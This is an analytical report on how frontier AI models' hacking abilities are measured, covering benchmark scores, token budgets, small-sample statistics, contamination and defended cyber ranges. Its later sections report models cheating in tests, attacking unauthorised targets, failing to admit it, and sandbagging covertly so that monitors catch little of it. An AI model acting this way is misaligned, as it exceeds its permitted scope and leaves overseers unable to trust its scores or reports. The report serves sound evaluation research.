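All these checks take place inside the company. The makers of the affected products provide an outside check when Irregular reports flaws to them, but only for successes that involve a new flaw. Readers have to wait for that check because Irregular withholds the details while people may still be running vulnerable versions.

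### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all three suites before its September 2026 release and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
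| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 zero-days, because some required only a known flaw. Irregular does not say how many did. One new flaw may also have solved several challenges, because the suite pairs systems with different goals. Irregular calls the challenges independent, but a model that can run code on a database server can probably also read the server's files.

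Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One affected several versions of a widely used open-source database, including the latest, and let the model run its own code with the database server's privileges. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code. On an ordinary installation, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

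The difficulty bands are less convincing than the totals. Sol solved about the same share of Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, so the bands were almost no help in predicting which ones it would fail. Astra did best on Easy challenges, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. That reversal may be chance. One split that fits all the published figures is 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges, and with groups of about that size, a gap of nine percentage points would not be unusual. Still, the results don't support the kind of claim SOLVE was designed for, that a model can handle one level and not the next.

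Irregular's own rule also requires the two models to run at the same time. Irregular states that both faced the same snapshot but gives no dates. If Sol ran earlier, flaws published between the two runs could have helped Astra. But the tests had no public internet access, so Astra could have learned of those flaws only in training, and that is unlikely to explain much of its 52-challenge lead.

Astra solved nine CyScenarioBench scenarios, compared with six for Sol, and was more reliable on the ones it could solve. With each scenario weighted equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at its nine, and Sol in 45% at its six. One of Astra's nine had not been solved by any earlier OpenAI model. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the suite's challenges.

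Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two domains, both failures must have been in evasion. Evasion is also the only domain where it barely improved on Sol. Because Astra is much better than Sol at finding flaws but only slightly better at hiding, it is most dangerous to organisations that don't monitor their networks, and its advantage over Sol may be smaller where a security team is on duty.

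OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra, assuming the same price per token for both models. The estimate therefore compares the models' token use, not what an attacker would pay. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes failed attempts. If it does, greater reliability explains much of the saving. On CyScenarioBench, the rise in success rate from 27% to 59% would cut the cost per success by more than half even if each attempt used as many tokens as before.

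Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, which fits Irregular's conclusion that the model could not attack fully hardened targets. But seven is a small sample, and a model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. Astra also broke into a hardened browser and operating system in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, so Irregular's result is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

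### Other models and other testers

Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved some demanding Atomic tasks but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench or FrontierCyber. In the scenarios, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to get further. AISI had found much the same on its own range, so the weakness is probably not specific to one test.

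Irregular places GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but says the other three did better on CyScenarioBench. It gives no scores for them, so readers can't compare Opus 4.6 with Astra. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.3-Codex's score of zero, since that model came out after GPT-5.2. Irregular may have counted partial progress, or tested GPT-5.2 again under better conditions.

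XBOW, a company that develops an automated system for finding weaknesses in clients' software, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that XBOW withheld either the program's source code or the model's access to a running copy. The model performed worse without the running copy than without the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. An evaluator who supplies only source code could therefore underestimate a model. XBOW also found that an agent using GPT-5.5 often matched or outperformed Mythos Preview at a lower cost if it had more time.

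OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes outside testing for different risks. Gray Swan, which makes automated tools for attacking AI systems, tested whether hidden instructions in documents and websites could hijack the model. SecureBio tested the model's abilities in biology. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks rather than hacking tasks, and METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

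More companies, including Wiz and Vals AI, are now building cyber benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Shortly after FrontierCyber came out, he said that evaluators were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits if clients distrust benchmarks. But Slater's proposal that tests also report how much effort and money a model needs to succeed is still sensible.

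## Drawing out and counting a model's best performance

The effort and money put into a test also affect whether the model succeeds. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools, a small token budget or a single attempt may record a failure, while an attacker with better tools and more patience could get the same model to succeed. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap by adjusting the tools, prompts, computing budget and number of attempts to draw out the model's best performance.

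Poor elicitation lowers a model's score and makes it look less dangerous than it is, so a developer that relies on the score may release the model without the safeguards its framework calls for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different agent software might have drawn out more capability.

### The conditions behind a score

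Outsiders may test a model while its developer is still training it, so the version they test can differ from the one released. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and later in six, but the two results came from different checkpoints with the same name. A test report should therefore identify the checkpoint as well as the model.

Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained not to refuse requests. This version does not always perform better. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, a helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure. Testing both versions is safer than assuming that the helpful-only one will perform best.

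Refusals matter because scoring programs usually record them as failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the quality problems in 6,390 transcripts of agent tests. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, below the 80% threshold. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%.

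That adjustment gives a cautious upper bound on a quiz, but it doesn't work for a long attack. If a model refuses at step 5 of 32, testers can't see how it would have handled the remaining 27 steps. AISI therefore tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers off. Until July 2026 it also allowed internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

The agent software also limits a model's measured performance. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI used one simple design for every model and regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what more elaborate software could achieve. OpenAI's own experts used a more elaborate setup when they had Astra attack a real browser, giving it web access and up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of the task in parallel. Its first working exploit took 29 hours, so it would have failed a test that stopped after a day.

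A model's score also depends on what the evaluator tells it during the run. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to expert-level academic questions. Resubmission raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but this kind of feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

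### Scores that are still rising

Of these conditions, AISI has studied the token budget most closely. It found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its narrow cyber tasks. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. The higher figure might put the model over a capability threshold, even though only the token budget has changed.

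AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which most resemble a real intrusion. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

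The token budget also affects how fast models' cyber capabilities appear to improve. For models released in the year before AISI's study, the trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few to show a model's best performance. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached that limit, and expected it to do better with more tokens. Earlier models had shown the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), which compared seven models on AISI's two ranges, reports that performance did not plateau at any token budget tested.

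This weakens any claim that a model cannot do something. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts with AISI's agent and 100 million tokens, but it might have done so with 500 million.

A performance curve that has flattened is better evidence of a limit. To judge whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model's average performance rose over the last doubling of the token budget and scaled that up to a tenfold increase. They called the remaining growth weak if it came to less than one percentage point. By this measure, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the narrow tasks at 50 million.

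Only the weakest and the strongest models had levelled off on the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early in the attack, while the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off at a high average, though below the full 32 steps. More tokens alone would probably have added little for that checkpoint. But this limit applies to the model combined with one simple agent, and the curve is based on five attempts.

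AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. At 50 million tokens, a single run on AISI's narrow tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The lowest point is a fair estimate of what an attacker with little money would spend. It is a poor limit for the test budget when the concern is a government, which might pay ten times as much for one important break-in.

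Evaluators must also decide whether to spend a token budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one full-length attempt, and judging by AISI's evidence, all ten would fail. In software engineering and mathematics, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget, and some did worse.

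### What ten attempts can settle

Most of the best-known range results rest on about ten attempts per model. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small sample, shows how imprecise they are. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Three successes in ten give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and six give about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap, so a true rate of 45%, for example, is compatible with either result.

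Overlap alone doesn't prove that the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good. If they were, and they had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would split those successes six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. It would take around 40 attempts per model to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable reliability.

Failing every attempt is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a success rate as high as about 26% at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level.

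A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Much lower rates are also dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that ten test attempts all fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts | Consecutive failures needed to exclude this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
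| 1% | 90% | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 92% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 99% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | Almost 100% | 9 |

If the true success rate is 5%, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures, but an attacker who makes 50 will probably get in. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 consecutive failures. At $85 per full-length attempt, AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that would cost about $25,000 for one model on one network. The result would still apply only to that network, agent and token budget.

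Showing that a model has a capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one, because one genuine success proves it. Kimi K3's single complete attack in ten attempts was enough, even though the interval for its true success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. Ruling a capability out requires showing that success is rare under every condition a determined attacker might arrange. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. To make that argument convincingly now, anyone using it would have to state what success rate they are ruling out, and with what budget and tools.

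The calculations assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a model can always break into three networks in ten and never into the other seven, its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts on one of those seven will all fail. Repetition helps most when an attacker doesn't mind which network he breaks into, since he can move on to another after each failure.

Published scores are also hard to compare because companies allow different numbers of attempts. In mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported whether a model solved a CTF at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI used 12. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts would have a 79% chance of passing under Anthropic's rule and a 46% chance under OpenAI's. Both companies tested helpful-only versions of their models, and neither reported training a version specifically for the tasks.

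AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps repeating a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This should use a limited budget better than making ten attempts at every task. But a series of failures can look stable long before it rules out a 1% success rate, so the evaluator still has to decide beforehand what success rate is too low to matter.

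### Answers the model has seen before

A success rules a capability in only if it is genuine, and a contaminated benchmark lets a model succeed from memory.

OpenAI suspects that memory helped Astra get its perfect score on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 published flaws. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must progress from reaching the faulty code to running its own code. Evaluators check for 16 capabilities along the way and combine the results of five attempts. A model that runs arbitrary code in any one attempt earns full marks for that flaw.

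Astra reached its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The scoring rule does not distinguish skill from memory. When Astra failed with the assigned flaw and exploited another one it remembered, it still met the condition for full marks. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the same system card, gives no credit in such cases, and a second AI model checks which flaw the exploit used. The stricter rule is better for measuring how well a model builds exploits, though which flaw an attacker uses makes little difference to the victim.

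In response, OpenAI built a newer set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it while using far fewer tokens, and found and exploited two unreported flaws, which it can't have memorised. These results are good evidence that Astra's skill is real, even if its perfect score on the old set is not. But each such set is limited to the suitable flaws disclosed within a few months, and because this one is internal, outsiders can't check whether its flaws are as hard as those in the old set.

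Private programs avoid this dependence on recent disclosures. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, has 262 tasks made from 19 programs that its designers wrote privately. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorization is unlikely to explain Astra's score, but a score this high leaves almost no room to measure the next model's progress.

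Keeping the tasks secret doesn't help if the test environment reveals the answer. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some checkpoints had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable's name.

### Breaking the rules of the test

Models also look for such shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI published a study of what it calls cheating, which means reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. For example, a model assigned to break into a target in a hacking test would be cheating if it broke into the machine that keeps the score.

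AISI used a language model to monitor runs for cheating. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had already found. Nobody had prompted the tested models to cheat.

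All five models tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 18%, which includes the rates of the other two OpenAI models, so the ranking of the three is unreliable. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more. It treats all the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

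These are attempts to cheat, and most of them may have failed. A successful attempt inflates the score, but a failed one can lower it because the model uses part of its budget attacking the wrong thing. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning also misses some cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

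So AISI uses the monitor and also has people read transcripts. AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time for this. The records can also be incomplete. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs.

Clearer rules help keep a model from attacking outside targets. In one AISI simulation, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

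The more fundamental remedy is to train models not to cheat, and OpenAI has some evidence that this can work. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of its runs. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services, so it is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

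### Models that do worse than they can

A model might also score low on purpose, perhaps to appear less dangerous than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging. Sandbagging mainly threatens attempts to rule a capability out, because a working exploit shows that the model has the capability even if it was holding back.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when told to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's also fell. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

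On software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught only 2.1% of the sandbagging when Astra was trying to hide it. The difficulty therefore does not seem limited to multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer leaves little trace. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The experiments show what Astra can do when instructed to sandbag, and are not evidence that it held back in its real evaluations.

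To hold back on tests but not in use, a model would first have to recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days. In a capability test, awareness is harmless if the model still tries its best, but evaluators cannot reliably confirm that it did.

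More realistic tests are one remedy for models recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, then asked another model to tell Astra's simulated runs from the originals. That model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

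Such counts include only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra can do much more than Sol without writing anything. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though contamination may have inflated the estimate.

Researchers are therefore looking for methods that don't rely on what a model writes. AISI has run an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Such monitors need access to the model's internals, which evaluators who can only send it prompts don't have.

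## From an undefended range to a hardened target

When a model takes over a simulated network, evaluators learn what it can do to that network. To conclude that it endangers real organisations, they have to assume four more things:

- Real networks resemble the simulated one.
- Real networks contain similar weaknesses.
- Real defenders would not have stopped the attack.
- Attackers can obtain the access the model started with.

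If one of these assumptions is false, the range result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, though it may still be. OpenAI's thresholds also require that the targets be hardened, but most ranges have no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Networks full of dead ends

The Last Ones has a planned route through its 20 or so machines. In a real company, most machines are of no use to an attacker, who has to work out which ones to ignore.

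PACEbench, a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, includes some of this clutter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 32 environments. Seventeen have one flaw on one machine, seven have several machines side by side, five require moving from one machine to the next, and three put a firewall in front of a vulnerable website. A model gets up to five attempts at each.

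Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.335 out of 1. It scored 0.59 on the single machines and 0.37 on the groups of machines, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The report attributes such drops to models wasting effort on harmless machines. That is plausible, but some of the groups contained no harmless machines, and the limit of 150 steps may have been too low for a whole network. All the models date from before February 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

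AgentCyberRange (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with eight ranges and 156 machines, only 43 of which lie on a route to the goal. Six models each had 500 steps and two hours per range. GPT-5.5 did best, compromising 31.7% of the targets on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%.

Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the network barely helped, raising its score to 32.5%. Information about the specific weaknesses raised it to 46.3%. GPT-5.5 apparently had more trouble finding weaknesses than working out the layout of the network. Models also failed to use what they had already captured. On one range, they broke into a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have taken them further.

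Clutter therefore makes attacks harder, though two hours is a short time for an intrusion. A large network also gives an attacker more chances to find a mistake, and size alone evidently offers little protection. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a test on a live network, where each participant had up to ten hours. The network belonged to a university and had about 8,000 machines, according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), and the AI agent outperformed nine of the ten human participants.

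### Are the weaknesses typical?

Experts plant flaws in a range so that someone can solve it. A real network might have flaws that lead nowhere.

The British government has some evidence on how common serious flaws are. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their own public code. The teams made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

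The trial shows that models can help find serious flaws in systems that people use. Experts guided the work and checked the results, and other controls already blocked some of the flaws, so the trial doesn't show that a model could have broken into those systems. The Centre warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

AISI also let models attack a copy of its own cloud platform that held no real data but had the same defences as the original. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, combined five steps into a route to other users' data. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the route and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

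AISI is only one organisation, but it employs security specialists and studies this threat. If its platform had an undiscovered route of this kind, less careful organisations probably have them too.

### Getting in

AISI's exercise, like its earlier ranges, began with the attacker already inside. Outsiders first have to get in, and an organisation may be better at preventing that than at stopping them once they are inside.

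An attacker can often get around this by stealing an employee's password or recruiting an insider. The range result is then evidence of what the attacker and the model could do together. It is weaker evidence that the model could carry out the whole operation alone, which matters if a threshold requires an end-to-end attack.

AgentCyberRange tests the first break-in separately, with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws in an average run, or 32.1% when told which pages contained them. It found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

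An attacker needs only one way in, so the number of applications exploited matters more than the share of flaws exploited. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. That figure overstates how often it would have gained a foothold, because many web flaws don't give an attacker control of the server, and the researchers had added 36 of the 110 flaws themselves. Even so, a score of 16% could mean that a much larger share of organisations is exposed.

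### Would defenders have stopped it?

Even the test on the live university network left this question open, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked.

In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The exercise tested only whether tools would detect the agent, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have stopped it in time.

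Some of AgentCyberRange's ranges have antivirus software that deletes malicious files, and some have an AI defender that reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. There are also honeypots, fake services meant to catch intruders. When the antivirus software deleted a malicious file, models could alter the file and quickly regain their foothold, but they kept triggering the honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs.

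The researchers conclude that stealth is still difficult for models. The test may exaggerate the difficulty, because they instructed models to "iterate aggressively" and scored them on the number of machines compromised, without deducting for alarms. They also did not repeat the runs with the defences switched off, so the effect of the defences on the scores is unknown.

PACEbench's evidence on defences is contradictory. Its text says that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but its results table credits three models with getting past one. The overall scores include that credit. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 0.27 instead of 0.335.

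Commercial defences can also fail against weaker models. In *BypassGym*, Yuan and Dong (2026) tested five lightweight models against six endpoint-protection products, and the most successful model got past them in 17 of 18 runs.

### The same network with and without a defender

The most direct way to measure the effect of defenders is to run the same attack with and without them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and either a second copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model as the defender. The defender had administrator access and could change settings, block traffic and replace passwords. On the two commercial ranges, it also had the network layout and a 30-minute head start.

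| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending all machines |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags, but every server unreachable |
| Commercial range, one company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
| Commercial range, two organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | None in about 7 hours |

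The complete defence of the 30-machine network is less impressive because the defender blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. In a real company, this would be a serious outage.

In the single company, the attacker still won. The defender changed the users' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools, so the attacker could get in and find the new passwords in the logs. The defence appears to have tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. But an earlier attack without a defender had also captured only 6 machines, partly because some workstations crashed.

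The result for the two organisations is also hard to interpret. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours to capture everything and took only three machines in its first four-hour session. The defended run lasted only seven hours, so the two runs are not fairly comparable. The attacker also captured nothing when the smaller model was defending, even though that model had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. The researchers attribute that outcome mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were in place from the start.

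The experiment had roughly one run per condition, so it can't establish how much a defender reduces an attacker's chances. Most of the researchers work for companies that develop security AI or sell cyber ranges, so they have an interest in demand for defended ranges. The experiment does show that adding a defender isn't enough to make a network a hardened target. The same attacker took over a company whose defender overlooked a default password, but made no progress against one with sensible settings and a badly confused defender.

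### Weakly defended victims

The usual reply to all these objections is that many real organisations are poorly defended. AISI relied on this point when, after Mythos Preview's success, it urged organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. An attacker who wants money can choose victims that have taken none of these steps.

Even good defences may not be enough if the attacker has many targets. Suppose an attack takes 200 actions, and each has a 1% chance of getting the attacker thrown out of the network. The attacker has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing. An attacker who tried this on 50 such networks would still take over about seven of them on average, assuming that nothing else went wrong and the defenders didn't warn each other.

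This is a good argument that a model which finishes an undefended range is dangerous, but whether the model has crossed a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. On a broad reading, OpenAI's High threshold covers mass attacks on weak networks. The Critical threshold is harder to reach this way because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the targets as "many well-protected systems". A model could break into thousands of neglected networks without meeting that description.

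A developer that wants its framework to cover such a model has to include attacks on weakly defended victims in the threshold. Otherwise, evaluators who are rightly worried about a result will be tempted to call the simulated network "hardened" even if it isn't.

### When the best models finish

Undefended ranges were once useful for ruling out danger. If a model with enough time and good tools could not cross an unguarded network, it was unlikely to cross a guarded one. Once a model finishes the range, evaluators can no longer make that argument, and they do not know how close the model is to crossing a guarded network.

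A range also stops distinguishing between the best models once they finish it every time. Ten successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval from about 72% to 100%, so two models with perfect scores might have true success rates of 75% and 99%. More attempts would eventually reveal that difference, but they would not show which model could get past a security team. Evaluators can still compare speed and cost, as AISI did when both of OpenAI's newest models solved Zero Energy every time.

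In April 2026, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models or reveal trends. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. A month later, the newer Mythos checkpoint had completed both of AISI's existing ranges.

Some static ranges were still hard for frontier models by then. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges are getting easier for these models, but in their tests, Opus 4.6 captured only 67 of 164 flags across eight undefended networks in one-hour sessions. It captured every flag in four small and medium-sized scenarios, and few or none in most of the larger ones. Bigger networks and longer attack routes can therefore keep a static range useful, though probably not for long.

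After the leading models have solved a range, evaluators can still run cheaper and open-weight models on it to find out when the same ability becomes widely available.

### What a harder range costs

A harder range needs more machines, ordinary users, defenders and a score for stealth. Each addition makes the test more realistic but the result harder to reproduce.

Simulated users matter because defenders have to distinguish an attack from everyday activity. On a network with no other activity, any login is suspicious, so a defender will look better than it is. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a range with simulated users on which five people experienced in reading logs acted as defenders. Three faced one version of an automated attacker and two faced another. The attacker was not a frontier model, and the defenders could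 use only one dashboard and a fixed list of responses. Five people are too few to measure how well human defenders perform, let alone how much their skill varies.

Using enough human defenders would be expensive. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 attempts. If each attempt lasts 12 hours and two defenders are on watch throughout, testing each model takes 960 hours of work, or 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. The evaluator would also need new defenders regularly, because people who have seen the attack once will recognise it the next time.

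*Synthetic APTs* (2026) measures stealth as the time between an attacker's first observable action and the first detection by an AI defender, and records what gave the attacker away. But early detection doesn't always limit the damage. In the single-company range of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the smaller defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. Yet the smaller defender lost 11 machines and Opus lost 6. Evaluators should therefore also record whether the defender removed the attacker, and how much damage the attacker did first.

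The score also has to count the harm the defence causes. In a separate experiment on repairing flawed software, Liu, Yu and colleagues counted a repair as a true success only if the attack failed and the service still worked. By that standard, the defender that made 30 machines unreachable would have failed. Evaluators should also tell the attacking model that alarms count against it, because otherwise it may set off alarms it could have avoided.

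AI defenders are cheaper than people. In the 30-machine experiment, one Opus 4.6 defender with access to every machine cost $1.31 for a one-hour session. AI defenders also improve along with the attackers, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to remain difficult without constant redesign. But a new defender changes the test. If next year's model succeeds less often, it may be a worse attacker or may have faced a better defender.

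Evaluators could avoid this by keeping the same defender. An open-weight model would work because, as AISI notes in its study of such models, the provider can't change or withdraw it. Results from different years would then be comparable, at least until attackers could beat that defender every time. To get both a steady measure and an early warning, evaluators would have to run each new model twice, once against the old defender and once against the best one available.

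## Keeping the test inside the range

Making a cyber test realistic also makes the model's mistakes dangerous. To measure what a model could do for a real attacker, an evaluator gives it internet access and has the developer switch off its cyber classifiers. A capable model is then told to break into a system while it can reach other people's computers and has few of the safeguards that protect the public from the released version. If it misjudges where the range ends, it may attack a system whose owner never agreed to take part.

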